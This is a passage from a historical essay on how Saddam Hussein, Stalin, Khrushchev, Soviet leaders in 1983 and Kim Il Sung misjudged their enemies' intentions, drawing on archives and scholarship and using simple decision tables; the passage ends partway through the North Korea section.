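Once the invasion began, commanders at the front reported one success after another. Party officials in the towns along the Euphrates claimed that militia attacks were driving the Americans back, which seemed plausible because the main American force was bypassing the towns. Saddam had put loyal politicians in charge of Iraq's regions, and no professional officers checked their reports before they reached Baghdad. On 30 March, American tanks were about a hundred miles south of Baghdad, refuelling for the final advance. That day, Saddam's secretary told the foreign minister to inform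 France and Russia that Iraq was winning and would accept only an unconditional American withdrawal.

As the Americans prepared to break through near Karbala, south-west of the capital, Saddam decided that this attack was a feint and that the real one would come from Jordan. Hamdani, whose troops faced the Americans, later said he had argued against the idea, but Saddam's order to move troops stood. Coalition aircraft destroyed many of the units that moved, and the defenders at Karbala lost their chance to prepare positions that might have held for more than a couple of hours. According to OODA Loop (2004), a secret Pentagon study of interrogations found that Iraq's defence ministry had also expected any ground attack to come through Jordan.

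### Misreading America

Saddam thought that France and Russia would prevent an invasion to protect their contracts in Iraq. If they failed, he expected American casualties to stop it, as he had also expected in 1991. The worst outcome he and many of his advisers seriously considered was a bombing campaign and the occupation of southern Iraq. Even as American tanks crossed the border, he feared an uprising more than the invasion. He left the oil wells and bridges intact partly because he expected to need the oil to pay for his government after the war and the bridges to move troops against rebels.

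Events since the Gulf War had reinforced Saddam's view of the Americans. They had left Somalia after losing a small number of soldiers, fought Serbia from the air and answered most of Iraq's provocations with air strikes. But Washington had not tried to conquer a capital in any of these conflicts, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 had changed what it was willing to do. In a lecture at Oxford, the political scientist Braut-Hegghammer (2023) said that Saddam thought the war in Afghanistan would keep the Americans busy, while other senior Iraqis feared that Iraq was next.

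Iraq's embassies reported the American build-up, so Saddam had accurate information about the deployments. The head of military intelligence later said that most knowledgeable Iraqis outside the inner circle secretly expected the war to end in occupation. It is unclear whether anyone told Saddam this. He was probably misinformed about what his generals believed, but he also disbelieved evidence he received.

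This explains why he was so unprepared for the invasion. It does not explain why he could not prove that he had disarmed.

### The cheater's dilemma

In April 1991 the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear programmes under inspection, and made this a condition for lifting sanctions. Iraqi scientists advised Hussein Kamil, Saddam's powerful son-in-law, to declare everything, because they thought the programmes were too large to hide. Braut-Hegghammer recounts that Kamil decided to declare only what he thought foreigners already knew. Within months, inspectors photographed a convoy of trucks carrying nuclear equipment out of a base they were visiting.

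Iraq secretly burned, blew up or buried thousands of chemical weapons and some biological ones that the inspectors had not found. Iraqi officials later said they had feared an attack if they admitted to having more weapons. But the inspectors wanted an account of every warhead, and nobody could any longer verify how many there had been. After his capture, Saddam admitted that destroying weapons without supervision had been a mistake.

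In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues that continued denial kept sanctions on Iraq in place, but each new admission reminded other governments that Iraq had lied and made them less willing to lift the sanctions.

In 1995, inspectors had strong evidence that Iraq had made biological weapons, and Iraqi officials debated whether to admit it. Tariq Aziz wanted to, since Iraq had already confessed to so much else. Kamil replied that Iraq had concealed these weapons within its chemical declarations, so an admission would reopen every file. As a compromise, Iraq admitted that it had produced large quantities of biological agents but claimed it had never put them into weapons, which hardly anyone could believe.

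In August, a month after that admission, Kamil fled to Jordan. Iraqi officials did not know what he would reveal, so they moved boxes of hidden documents to his chicken farm and hinted that the inspectors should look there. The officials were genuinely trying to be open, but sceptical governments took the episode as proof that Iraq was always hiding something.

Fear also kept officials from complying when Saddam ordered disclosure. Ministers spent hours assuring their staff that an order to cooperate was genuine and that refusing could mean war. Some employees still disobeyed. Others hid valuable documents, in a few cases in their own gardens, hoping to sell them or waiting for the regime to fall. Some senior officials did not believe Saddam when he said that Iraq had no banned weapons. The American-led Iraq Survey Group, which searched for such weapons after the invasion, found that his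 subordinates often acted on what they took to be his indirect or implied orders, so an official could reasonably wonder whether an order to tell the truth was a test.

Excessive caution did further damage. In early 2002 Iraqi officials considered publishing their old weapons declarations in newspapers to rebut American and British accusations. Their reasons for not doing so included treaty obligations and the need to protect former suppliers, but they never mentioned having an active programme to hide. Later that year they told their staff not to mention nerve gas in any message, to avoid suspicion, but the instruction looked like an attempt to hide evidence.

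Another common explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons. United Nations inspectors suggested this as early as 1992, and it may explain some of his early reluctance. But it fits his behaviour in 2002 poorly. The National Security Archive records that Iraq submitted a 12,000-page declaration that December stating that it had no such weapons programmes. Time's *What Saddam Was Really Thinking* reports that he also told his generals in late 2002 that Iraq did not have the weapons, and Aziz said their morale collapsed when they learned they would have to fight without them.

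### The assurance dilemma

*The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) argues that the cheater's dilemma explanation puts too much blame on Iraqi mismanagement. In this account, Saddam and his advisers took American threats seriously and wanted relief, but gradually concluded that nothing they did would bring it. This is the assurance dilemma, which had also affected Saddam's thinking about leaving Kuwait.

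An early form of this view appears in a recording from August 1991. Saddam complained to his advisers that he had given up his missiles and his chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and that the Americans had not given him even "a piece of bread" in return. This was unfair, because Iraq was still deceiving the inspectors and Washington could not reward disarmament without being able to verify it. But he was partly right, since President George H. W. Bush had said publicly in May that he did not want to lift sanctions while Saddam remained in power.

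*Sanctions with Inspectors*, the book's chapter on Iraq, rates how credible the promise of relief was in each phase. It rates the threat of punishment as highly credible throughout.

| Period | Iraq's behaviour | Credibility of relief |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–93 | Destroyed its weapons, hid the evidence and accepted monitoring | Medium |
| 1994 | Moved troops towards Kuwait | Low |
| 1995 | Disclosed much more after Kamil defected | Medium |
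| 1996–98 | Stopped cooperating with inspectors | Low |
| 2002 | Readmitted inspectors | Low |
| 2003 | Saddam refused to step down | Lower still |

Until 2002, Iraq's cooperation rose and fell fairly closely with the chance of sanctions relief. In 1994, for example, Saddam told his advisers that massing troops near Kuwait might force other countries to lift the sanctions. Hamdani remembered the deployment as preparation for a second invasion. In either case, Saddam pulled the troops back after American forces arrived.

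The match between relief and cooperation is suggestive, but the ratings are not an independent test because they come largely from the same records as the account of Iraq's behaviour. Pauly also acknowledges that the theory fails to explain why Saddam readmitted inspectors in 2002, when he had little hope of relief. The threat of invasion probably mattered more.

The theory explains why a stronger threat can fail to produce cooperation. Suppose a ruler would lose 100 if he were punished and 10 if he disclosed everything.

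| Chance of punishment if he refuses | Chance if he complies | Punishment avoided | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 40 | Complies |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 5 | Refuses |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 4 | Refuses |

Making the threat more credible does not help in the last case, because the ruler expects to suffer either way.

By 1997 Saddam's pessimism was justified. Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, said the United States disagreed with countries that wanted to lift sanctions if Iraq met its weapons obligations. The next year Congress passed a law that made removing him American policy. Saddam told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them, and even a frank adviser with perfect information would have had difficulty arguing with him.

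### Misperception on both sides

Charles Duelfer, who led the Iraq Survey Group, and the political scientist Stephen Dyson put more weight on mutual misunderstanding. In *Chronic Misperception and International Conflict* (2011), they argued that neither Iraq nor the United States would have chosen such a long conflict if it had fully understood the other. Saddam thought his secular government was a natural partner for Washington against Iran and Islamist extremists. American officials assumed that such a secretive government must be hiding weapons.

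The American assumption went back to at least October 1991, when the CIA judged that Iraq was concealing its programmes mainly to preserve future options and much less to hide past offences. Braut-Hegghammer considers that a sensible conclusion at the time, but American officials never seriously revisited it as Iraq disclosed more.

Steve Coll writes in *The Achilles Trap* that Saddam thought the CIA was so capable that it must know he had disarmed. If so, he would have regarded the accusations as a pretext and seen little use in answering them. This mistake was important, but frightened advisers did not necessarily cause it, because they could not have known how badly American intelligence had misjudged Iraq.

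These accounts are compatible if they describe different beliefs that Saddam held. He was largely right that Washington would not reward him for disarming, but wrong about how much it knew and how far it would go to overthrow him.

### Which errors changed the outcome

The false reports from the battlefield probably mattered least, because Iraq would have lost anyway. The most damaging mistake was hiding the programmes and secretly destroying weapons in 1991, which left Iraq without the proof of disarmament it later needed. The scientists had correctly advised Kamil to declare everything. Following that advice might not have ended sanctions while Saddam stayed in power, but it would have weakened the case for war in 2003.

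By late 2002 more information could have helped only a little. Iraqi officials proposed ways to settle the remaining questions about the old weapons, and Hans Blix, the chief United Nations inspector, thought some could work within months. Whether settling those questions could have prevented the war depends partly on why the United States wanted to invade. According to *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023), some scholars think the Bush administration mainly feared that Iraq would pass weapons to terrorists, while others think it wanted to extend American dominance. Convincing evidence of disarmament might have removed the first motive but not the second. President George W. Bush had also said in April 2002 that he had decided Saddam had to go.

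In March 2003 Bush gave Saddam 48 hours to leave Iraq. No disclosure about weapons could meet that demand, and Bush said privately that American troops would go in even if Saddam left. If someone had convinced Saddam that Baghdad would fall, he might still have been persuaded to go into exile, which might have saved his life. But Saddam would have had to trust his enemies not to pursue him there, and little in the previous twelve years had given him reason to.

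Most of this history concerns compellence, since the United States was trying to make Saddam give up weapons and then power, but it also offers some evidence about deterrence. After the inspectors left in 1998, some Iraqi scientists proposed new weapons programmes. Officials turned them down because the work would violate United Nations resolutions and risk punishment, according to documents that Braut-Hegghammer studied. Saddam kept asking for confirmation that no programme was active. As the invasion approached, he refused requests from Qusay and some officers to mine the Gulf or strike first in Kuwait, because he did not want Iraq to be blamed for starting a war.

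Saddam held back on weapons partly out of fear. Iraq was also short of money, and he probably hoped to rebuild his arsenal after sanctions ended. He badly misjudged how far the Americans would go, but he was still careful not to give them an excuse to attack.

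## Soviet archives: 1941, 1962 and 1983

Saddam Hussein's records show how badly an unchallenged ruler could misjudge his enemies, but not whether he would have done better with colleagues who could restrain him. Soviet history allows a comparison between more and less constrained leaders of the same state. In 1941 nobody could overrule Stalin or remove him. In 1962 Nikita Khrushchev dominated the party leadership, but it could still depose him, and did so two years later. By 1983 Yuri Andropov was gravely ill and governed with a few senior colleagues.

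The Soviet evidence is patchier than Saddam's tapes. Historians have notes from leaders' meetings, published selections of intelligence reports and the files of former allies such as East Germany. The archive of the KGB, the Soviet security service, has never been open to scholars in general.

### The warnings of 1941

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, less than two years after the two countries signed a non-aggression pact. German forces destroyed much of the Soviet air force on the ground and encircled hundreds of thousands of soldiers. By one count, Stalin had received 87 credible warnings, according to Steury's (2006) review of David Murphy's book *What Stalin Knew*. Murphy, a retired CIA officer, worked from published Soviet documents.

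Some of the warnings were very good. Murphy's *What Stalin Knew* describes a December 1940 report from Rudolf von Scheliha, a German diplomat spying for Moscow, that Hitler planned to declare war the following March. In late March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Stalin's Blindness*, the Soviet military mission in Bucharest reported that the Romanian general staff expected a German attack in two or three months. The Presidential Library's Russian document collection *June (before June 22)* includes a report on German, Hungarian and Romanian troops near the border that Lavrenty Beria, the head of the interior ministry, sent Stalin on 5 June.

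Filipp Golikov, the head of military intelligence, passed on many of the facts but added reassurance. On 20 March he sent the leadership a summary of possible German plans, including one close to the real plan, in which three army groups would advance towards Leningrad, Moscow and Kiev. But he concluded that Germany would most probably attack only after defeating Britain or making peace with it. He dismissed documents predicting war that spring as disinformation from British or perhaps even German intelligence. A HistoryNet review of Murphy's book adds that some reports never reached Stalin and that officials altered others to fit his views.

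Golikov had good reason to be careful. His predecessor, Ivan Proskurov, had insisted on telling Stalin the truth and lost his job in July 1940. Stalin's police had already shot at least four of the men who ran military intelligence before Proskurov, and the purges had killed three of the army's five marshals. Proskurov was shot in October 1941, while Golikov went on to a successful career.

Officers in the field were also discouraged from preparing for an attack. In June 1941 the commander of the Kiev military district moved some units into forward positions. The general staff told him to cancel the order and name whoever had given it, because the move might provoke the Germans.

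### Why Stalin did not believe them

Golikov's caution cannot explain what happened in June, because by then Stalin was also receiving blunt warnings from a separate service. On 16 June the state security service's Berlin station, citing a source in the German air ministry, reported that Germany had finished its preparations and could strike at any time. Pavel Fitin, the head of foreign intelligence, recalled in Espionage History Archive's *Soviet Intelligence in World War II* (2015) that Stalin summoned him and his minister the next afternoon. Fitin did not doubt the report. Stalin wrote on it that the "source" was spreading disinformation and that the minister could send him back to his mother, adding an obscenity.

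Stalin's main problem was therefore disbelief rather than misinformation. Enough accurate information reached him, though filtering made it easier to reject. When he doubted Fitin's agents, he could turn to Golikov, his head of military intelligence, and find an expert who agreed with him. But Golikov knew what Stalin thought, so his agreement added little information.

Stalin also had reasons to distrust the warnings. He was convinced that Hitler would not start a second war before finishing the one against Britain, and he knew that Britain would benefit if Germany and the Soviet Union fought each other. Suppose he saw a 10% chance of a German attack that summer, and thought an agent would report an attack 90% of the time if one was planned. If he expected a false report only 5% of the time when no attack was planned, a single warning would raise his estimate to 67%. But if he thought foreign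 agents would plant such a report 80% of the time anyway, the same warning would raise it to only 11%. Further warnings would make little difference if he assumed they all came from the same plot.

The signals were also less clear than they look in hindsight. Steury thinks Murphy accepts too many of them as evidence of a coming attack. German troops had various reasons to move around eastern Europe in 1940, and the date Scheliha gave passed without a war. Stalin had no particular reason to trust Churchill or Roosevelt, who both tried to warn him. Another warning, from the German ambassador in Moscow, must have looked like a trick.

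Germany worked hard to mislead Stalin. Murphy reprints two letters, apparently from Hitler, claiming that German troops were moving east to escape British bombing and to hide preparations for invading Britain. In one, Hitler promises on his honour not to attack the Soviet Union. The letters' authenticity is uncertain, but the same cover story reached Moscow by other routes.

In *Grand Delusion* (1999), the historian Gabriel Gorodetsky makes the fullest case that Stalin was reasoning rather than deluding himself. Anderson (2000) describes the book as the first study of Soviet decisions in this period to draw thoroughly on both Soviet and Western archives. In Gorodetsky's account, Stalin knew that the purges had left his army unfit for war and wanted time to rebuild it. He put troops near the border as a show of strength, let German aircraft photograph Soviet territory to avoid starting a fight,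 and expected Hitler to make demands before attacking.

For most of the spring, British intelligence also believed that Hitler was massing troops to extract concessions, even though its analysts did not work for a dictator and could read some German coded messages. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee did not conclude until 12 June that he had decided to attack.

By that comparison, Stalin's judgment in April or May looks like a reasonable mistake. His judgment in the last ten days before the invasion is much harder to defend, because he held to it even as the British changed their minds. On 14 June the Soviet news agency publicly denied the rumours of war. The army's leaders asked to put the border troops on alert, and Stalin refused. He agreed only late on 21 June, after a German deserter had crossed the lines, and he still told his troops not to respond to provocations. The order reached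 many units too late.

Stalin had already taken some precautions, calling up several hundred thousand reservists under the cover of training and beginning to move armies west. If he had believed the warnings of a German attack, he would probably also have dispersed his aircraft and alerted his troops earlier. This could have prevented some of the worst losses of the first day, though it would not have fixed the army's underlying weaknesses.

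In 1941 Stalin catastrophically underrated the danger of a German attack. This misjudgment made him more passive, so it was not a failure to deter him. He was so afraid of starting a war with Germany that he hardly prepared for one.

Hitler was the ruler whom the prospect of war did not deter. Steury notes that German intelligence greatly underestimated Soviet strength. In the summer of 1942 Hitler admitted to the Finnish commander, Carl Gustaf Mannerheim, that he would have called anyone crazy who told him a country could start a war with 35,000 tanks. But he added that he would have invaded even if he had known, though the decision would have been harder.

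Hitler may have been saving face in front of an ally. If he meant what he said, his aims explain the invasion better than his terrible information does. He wanted an empire in the east and thought racial war was inevitable, and an accurate count of Soviet tanks would not have changed his mind about either.

### Missiles under the palm trees

Khrushchev's decision to put nuclear missiles in Cuba is a clearer case of bad news failing to reach the leader. In May 1962 he feared that the United States would invade Cuba and overthrow Fidel Castro. He also resented American missiles near Soviet borders and wanted a quick way to narrow the large American lead in nuclear weapons.

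Khrushchev raised the idea with the Presidium, the party's ruling body, on 21 May. An official's notes of the meeting are translated in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol* (1962). Khrushchev proposed to station the missiles secretly and announce them afterwards, and called this "an offensive policy". The Presidium took two meetings over four days to approve the plan, which suggests that some members had doubts.

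The deputy premier, Anastas Mikoyan, was one of them. According to HistoryNet's review of Serhii Plokhy's *Nuclear Folly*, Mikoyan argued that the Americans would easily find the launchers, because Cuba had so little cover, and bomb them. This would probably kill Soviet soldiers, and Moscow would have to decide how to respond. Khrushchev eventually told him to stop talking about it. Garthoff's *Cuban Missile Crisis* points out that Khrushchev's memoirs leave out his colleagues' views. Many of the details come from Mikoyan's son, who had an obvious interest in his father's reputation, though the two long meetings support the general picture.

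Khrushchev did send people to check whether the plan would work. Marshal Sergei Biryuzov, the head of the missile forces, flew to Cuba at the end of May disguised as an agricultural engineer called Petrov. He told Khrushchev that the missiles could stand unnoticed among the palm trees. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Khrushchev's son Sergei, a missile engineer, never understood how his father could have believed this. *Soviet Deception in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hansen, 2002) reports that Mikoyan thought Biryuzov was a fool.

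In July a more competent officer, Igor Statsenko, surveyed the sites from a helicopter. Radchenko and Zubok, in *Blundering on the brink*, use newly released Soviet documents to show that he found palms standing 40 to 50 feet apart and covering only a sixteenth of the ground. Statsenko and his fellow officers told their superiors that nobody could hide missiles there, but the news apparently never reached Khrushchev.

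Fear of Khrushchev may have stopped it, though he was far less dangerous to his officers than Stalin had been. Secrecy was at least as important. The general staff gave the initial planning to five officers, who used no secretaries and wrote everything by hand. For months nobody sent messages about the operation, even in code, so couriers carried every document. The planners sent camouflage nets designed for Russian pine forests. None of them was a missile specialist, according to an account by General Viktor Yesin, who served in Cuba during the crisis, summarised by the Belfer Center.

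Saddam had hidden his plan for Kuwait from his own generals for a similar reason. Any ruler who keeps a plan secret to surprise an enemy also hides it from the people most likely to spot its flaws, even if his advisers are brave enough to point them out.

Khrushchev also wrongly believed that Kennedy would have to accept the missiles once they were in place. Better information about whether palm trees could hide the missiles would not have corrected this mistake. His low opinion of Kennedy came partly from the president's handling of the failed Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961 and from their meeting in Vienna that year.

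In May 1962 this was partly a guess about a decision Kennedy had not yet made. He did not publicly warn the Soviet Union against placing offensive missiles in Cuba until September, when the operation was well under way. American analysts misjudged Khrushchev too, concluding in mid-September that he was unlikely to send the missiles because it would be too risky.

The September warnings nevertheless gave Khrushchev a chance to stop, but he went ahead. The Cubans had also suggested announcing the deployment openly to avoid an American overreaction, but he insisted on secrecy. If he had known that the Americans would certainly find the missiles before they were ready, he would probably have accepted the Cuban proposal or sent only conventional forces, since his plan depended on presenting Kennedy with a finished deployment.

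### How Khrushchev retreated

An American spy plane photographed the launch sites in Cuba on 14 October 1962. On 22 October, Kennedy announced a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. According to notes in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, Khrushchev told the Presidium that night that he had wanted to intimidate the United States, not to start a war. He said the tragedy was that the Americans might attack and that the Soviet response could grow into a large-scale war.

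Three days later he told his colleagues that it might be necessary to dismantle the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba. He reasoned that "if we fire, they will also fire," according to the longer version of the notes in the Wilson Center Digital Archive. He joked that Kennedy was frightened, insisted that withdrawing was not cowardice and pointed out that Soviet missiles could reach the United States from Soviet territory. A second set of notes in the same archive records that his colleagues called the new approach correct and reasonable, just as they had approved the original plan. He also ordered a ship with a special cargo to turn back.

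Their agreement may not have meant much, but Khrushchev knew what a nuclear war would be like without a brave adviser to tell him. His error about the palm trees and his low opinion of Kennedy mattered while the danger seemed distant, but they did little to keep him from seeing it once American ships were blocking the way to Cuba and American aircraft were preparing to attack.

Khrushchev still bargained, and on 27 October he decided to demand that the Americans also remove their missiles from Turkey, according to documents in the Wilson Center Digital Archive. By the next day he probably thought Kennedy was running out of patience, and he agreed to withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove the missiles from Turkey.

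Khrushchev could correct his mistake because sending the missiles did no irreparable damage. Crews could take them apart and ship them home. He also had five months between the decision and the crisis, and then almost a week between Kennedy's speech and the final agreement. If he had started by firing the missiles, he would have learned about his mistake too late to correct it.

Even though Khrushchev saw the danger clearly, that week was still dangerous because he did not control everyone who could make the crisis worse. On 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American plane without permission from Moscow. The night before, Castro had written to Khrushchev urging a nuclear strike on the United States if it invaded. According to Zubok's *Dismayed by the Actions of the Soviet Union* (1995), the letter alarmed Moscow and became an excuse to keep Cuba out of the negotiations.

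Unlike Saddam in Kuwait, Khrushchev had a way out that kept him in power and let him claim a gain. The retreat still hurt his standing and was among his colleagues' complaints when they removed him in 1964, but he was not killed. It is hard to say whether he retreated because his colleagues could remove him or because any Soviet leader would have feared nuclear war. The notes fit the second explanation better, since they contain no sign that his colleagues pushed him to retreat.

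### Searching for signs of an attack

Many of the men who later ran the Soviet armed forces had lived through Germany's surprise attack in June 1941 as young officers, and they were determined not to dismiss warnings again. By the early 1980s they had new reasons to worry. President Ronald Reagan was building more accurate missiles and planned a defence against Soviet ones, and the United States was about to put missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet targets with very little warning.

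The KGB and its allies responded with Project RYaN (a Russian abbreviation for "nuclear missile attack"), an effort to detect Western preparations for a surprise strike. In February 1983 the KGB sent some of its foreign stations a list of things to look for. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) describes indicators ranging from troop movements to unusually full government car parks, blood drives, the closure of museums to evacuate their contents and the mass slaughter of livestock. The final list, which the services did not complete until 1986, had 292 items.

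A list like this will always produce alarms. If each item had a 2% chance of turning up by coincidence in a given week, about six would do so on average. An officer who knew the country might ignore them, but Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for the British, said that stations had to report alarming information even when they did not believe it. The US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviewed the episode in 1990, thought this created a cycle in which anxious leaders asked for more reports and the reports made them more anxious.

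Reporting was distorted in this case even though the leadership was not a personalist regime. Andropov could not dismiss colleagues such as the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, the way Stalin had dismissed Proskurov. Officers in London did not expect to be executed for reporting that all was calm, but Moscow had told them what it was looking for, and a sceptical report could look like laziness. A bureaucracy can therefore distort its own reporting just by asking leading questions, even without one-man rule.

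It is less certain whether these reports frightened anyone at the top. Miles argues that in 1983 RYaN was still mostly a research project on using computers to analyse intelligence. Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told his East German counterparts barely a month before the supposed crisis of that November that the central decisions about RYaN had yet to be made. Markus Wolf, who ran East German foreign intelligence, considered it a waste of time. Gordievsky himself said that Soviet intelligence professionals did not take the warning system seriously.

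If so, the leaders' suspicion protected them from distorted reports, as suspicion protects the ruler in Egorov and Sonin's model. Such reports do much less harm when their readers know how they were produced.

### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff rehearsed the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the scenario, Soviet forces invaded West Germany and used chemical weapons, and NATO eventually responded with nuclear strikes. Gordievsky later said that on 8 or 9 November the KGB centre sent its stations an urgent telegram about an alert at American bases, and that Moscow feared the exercise was cover for a real attack.

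The advisory board concluded that American actions might unintentionally have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger", according to the National Security Archive (2015), which obtained the board's report. The board also believed that important Soviet leaders genuinely feared an American attack. But it was more cautious about the exercise, saying that Soviet commanders "may have been seriously concerned" and that the depth of their concern was hard to gauge.

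American intelligence agencies had been divided. An official estimate in May 1984 held that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war. An editorial note in the State Department's documentary history, published by the National Security Archive, describes the reporting of 1983 and 1984 as varied, with some of it more alarming than the estimate. Leonard Perroots, an Air Force general, had noticed Soviet forces going on alert during the exercise and had advised against raising the American alert level in response. He was so dissatisfied with the official view that he wrote a memorandum about it as he retired in 1989, which led to the board's review.

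Miles responds to the board mainly with Warsaw Pact records. East German officers had described Able Archer accurately in advance and stressed that its nuclear part did not reflect NATO's real intentions. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, reported no sign of preparations for war. A Czechoslovak military intelligence report gave the exercise barely more than a page. The Politburo, as the Presidium was called by then, discussed domestic matters at its next meeting, on 15 November. Several senior officials, including Mikhail Gorbachev, later said they had never heard the exercise described as a danger.

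Miles also points to the night of 26 September, when a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, and the general staff accepted his view at once. People who expected a surprise attack would have been more reluctant to dismiss the warning. The Soviet alert in November also suggests calm, because it ended on the 9th, just as the exercise moved on to nuclear weapons. If Moscow had thought the exercise was cover for a strike, it would have had the most reason to stay on alert then.

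American documents released in February 2021 strengthened the case that the war scare was real. In one of them, a letter, Perroots wrote that Soviet fighter-bomber units in East Germany had loaded nuclear bombs onto some of their aircraft. Kaplan (2021), in *Apocalypse Averted*, concluded that the United States and the Soviet Union had come closer to nuclear war than historians had known. The National Security Archive (2013) had already shown that the exercise had at least four features that earlier ones lacked, so Soviet observers could not treat it as entirely routine. Miles (2021) was not persuaded and repeated his case a month after the release in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*.

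American intercepts are good evidence of what Soviet air force units did, but a unit can load bombs as a precaution or as a signal without its government expecting war. The Eastern European files, though good evidence that well-placed observers understood the exercise, cannot show what a few Soviet commanders said to one another. Former officials may also remember themselves as calmer than they were. Until Moscow opens the relevant military and KGB files, the most likely account is that some commanders took the exercise seriously as a possible threat, while the political leadership did not expect an attack and never came close to ordering one.

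Andropov's statements fit this account. In July 1981, when he still ran the KGB, he told the East German security chief that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. He thought the Americans wanted enough military superiority to force the Soviet Union to give in. In 1983 he told a visiting American diplomat that war could come through miscalculation. He overrated American hostility, but he seems to have understood that American leaders were also afraid of nuclear war.

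### When a leader overrates the threat

Unlike Stalin, who underrated a threat, the Soviet leaders of 1983 exaggerated one. Exaggerated fear of an opponent can make a leader more cautious, as it probably did Saddam in 1991. But it also makes waiting look more dangerous, and a leader who expects an attack may strike first.

Suppose a leader would lose 1,000 if the enemy struck first and 700 if he struck first, because the enemy could still retaliate. If neither side attacks, he loses nothing.

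| Believed chance of an imminent attack | Loss from striking first | Expected loss from waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 700 | 10 | Waits |
| 20% | 700 | 200 | Waits |
| 80% | 700 | 800 | Strikes |
| 20% | 150 | 200 | Strikes |

If the true chance of an enemy attack is 1%, a leader who expects heavy retaliation can overrate it twentyfold and still wait. That is why years of alarming reports from embassies were not enough to start a war. The last row is more worrying, because a moderate exaggeration is enough to make him attack if he thinks a first strike would destroy most of the enemy's weapons.

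A false alarm can also move a leader from the first row to the third within minutes. When a bureaucracy distorts information slowly, sceptics like Wolf have time to object, but Petrov had to decide almost immediately. His false alarm came from a new and unreliable satellite system, not from flattery.

Overrating a threat did lead to deaths in 1983, though on a much smaller scale. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed over Soviet territory, killing all 269 people on board. Kryuchkov told the East Germans that Soviet officials had been convinced the plane was spying, and that they would not have fired had they known the truth. In November the Politburo decided that Soviet forces would not shoot down the next aircraft that strayed in the same way.

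A leader who underrates a threat may need a clearer warning, but one who overrates it needs reassurance. Some American officials understood this before NATO's Able Archer exercise in November 1983, and they kept Reagan, his vice-president and the joint chiefs of staff out of it so that Moscow would not mistake it for preparation for a real attack. On 18 November Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that someone ought to tell them nobody in Washington intended one.

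## North Korea: archives for 1950, outside observation since

The Soviet archives also contain the only detailed record of a North Korean leader deciding to go to war. In June 1950 Kim Il Sung, the country's founder, invaded South Korea after assuring Stalin that he would win quickly, before the Americans could arrive. Since the 1953 armistice, North Korea has carried out many smaller attacks but has not invaded again. Its own archives are closed, so much less is known about how Kim's grandson, Kim Jong Un, makes decisions.

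### Why Stalin refused in 1949

Soviet and American forces divided Korea at the 38th parallel in 1945, and each left behind a government that wanted to rule the whole country. Kim Il Sung could not attack without Stalin's permission and weapons. Weathersby (2002), in *Should We Fear This?*, reconstructs how he got both. The paper uses documents that the Cold War International History Project, a research programme in Washington, obtained from Moscow, and others that Russian scholars later quoted.

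Kim Il Sung first asked Stalin for permission to invade the South in March 1949. Stalin refused because the northern army was not strong enough, American troops were still in the South, and crossing the 38th parallel would break an agreement with the United States and make American intervention more likely.

The next month Stalin decided that the Americans were planning to withdraw so that the South would be free to attack. In fact, the Americans feared that the South would collapse without them, and the general in charge of their military advisers warned the South Koreans that they would lose American aid if they invaded the North. Terentii Shtykov, the Soviet ambassador in Pyongyang, had an intelligence network in Seoul that should have known this. But he repeated Stalin's conclusion to him with supporting detail, perhaps to protect himself. This made Stalin more cautious. He ordered Kim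 not to provoke the South and closed a Soviet naval base in North Korea to avoid being drawn into a war.

In September Kim asked to seize the Ongjin peninsula, southern territory on the west coast. Gromyko (1949), the Soviet deputy foreign minister, asked in *Telegram from Gromyko to Tunkin at the Soviet Embassy in Pyongyang* how much help Kim expected from communist partisans in the South and what the Americans might do. Tunkin (1949) replied frankly in *Telegram from Tunkin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* that Kim expected little help from the partisans, though Kim's foreign minister, Pak Hon-yong, disagreed. Kim also said that Koreans would react badly if the North started a war, then said the opposite a day later under the influence of a colleague who had come to translate.

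Tunkin advised against the operation. He thought it would probably grow into a full war that the North could not win quickly, and that the Americans would intervene more decisively than they had in China. While drafting Moscow's refusal, Gromyko and the defence minister predicted that the United States would take the matter to the United Nations and get approval to send troops, as it did the following summer.

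### Who misinformed whom in 1950

At the end of January 1950 Stalin told Kim that he was ready to help. Kim and Pak spent most of April in Moscow. Nobody has found minutes of their talks with Stalin, but a Soviet party summary gives his reasons for changing his mind. The Chinese communists had won their war without the Americans fighting to stop them, and they could spare troops for Korea. China and the Soviet Union were now allies, and the Soviet Union had the atomic bomb. Information from the United States also suggested that "the prevailing mood is not to interfere".

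Kim and Pak then made several promises, which the evidence available at the time supported to very different degrees.

| Claim in April 1950 | Evidence available before the invasion | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The North would win in three days | Tunkin had ruled out a quick victory in September, though the North then received many more weapons | Seoul fell in three days, but the war lasted three years |
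| 200,000 party members would lead an uprising | The Soviet embassy counted 5,250 partisans in the South | There was no major uprising |
| The Americans would not intervene | American policy suggested this, but Soviet officials had predicted the opposite in 1949 | President Truman committed ground troops within a week |

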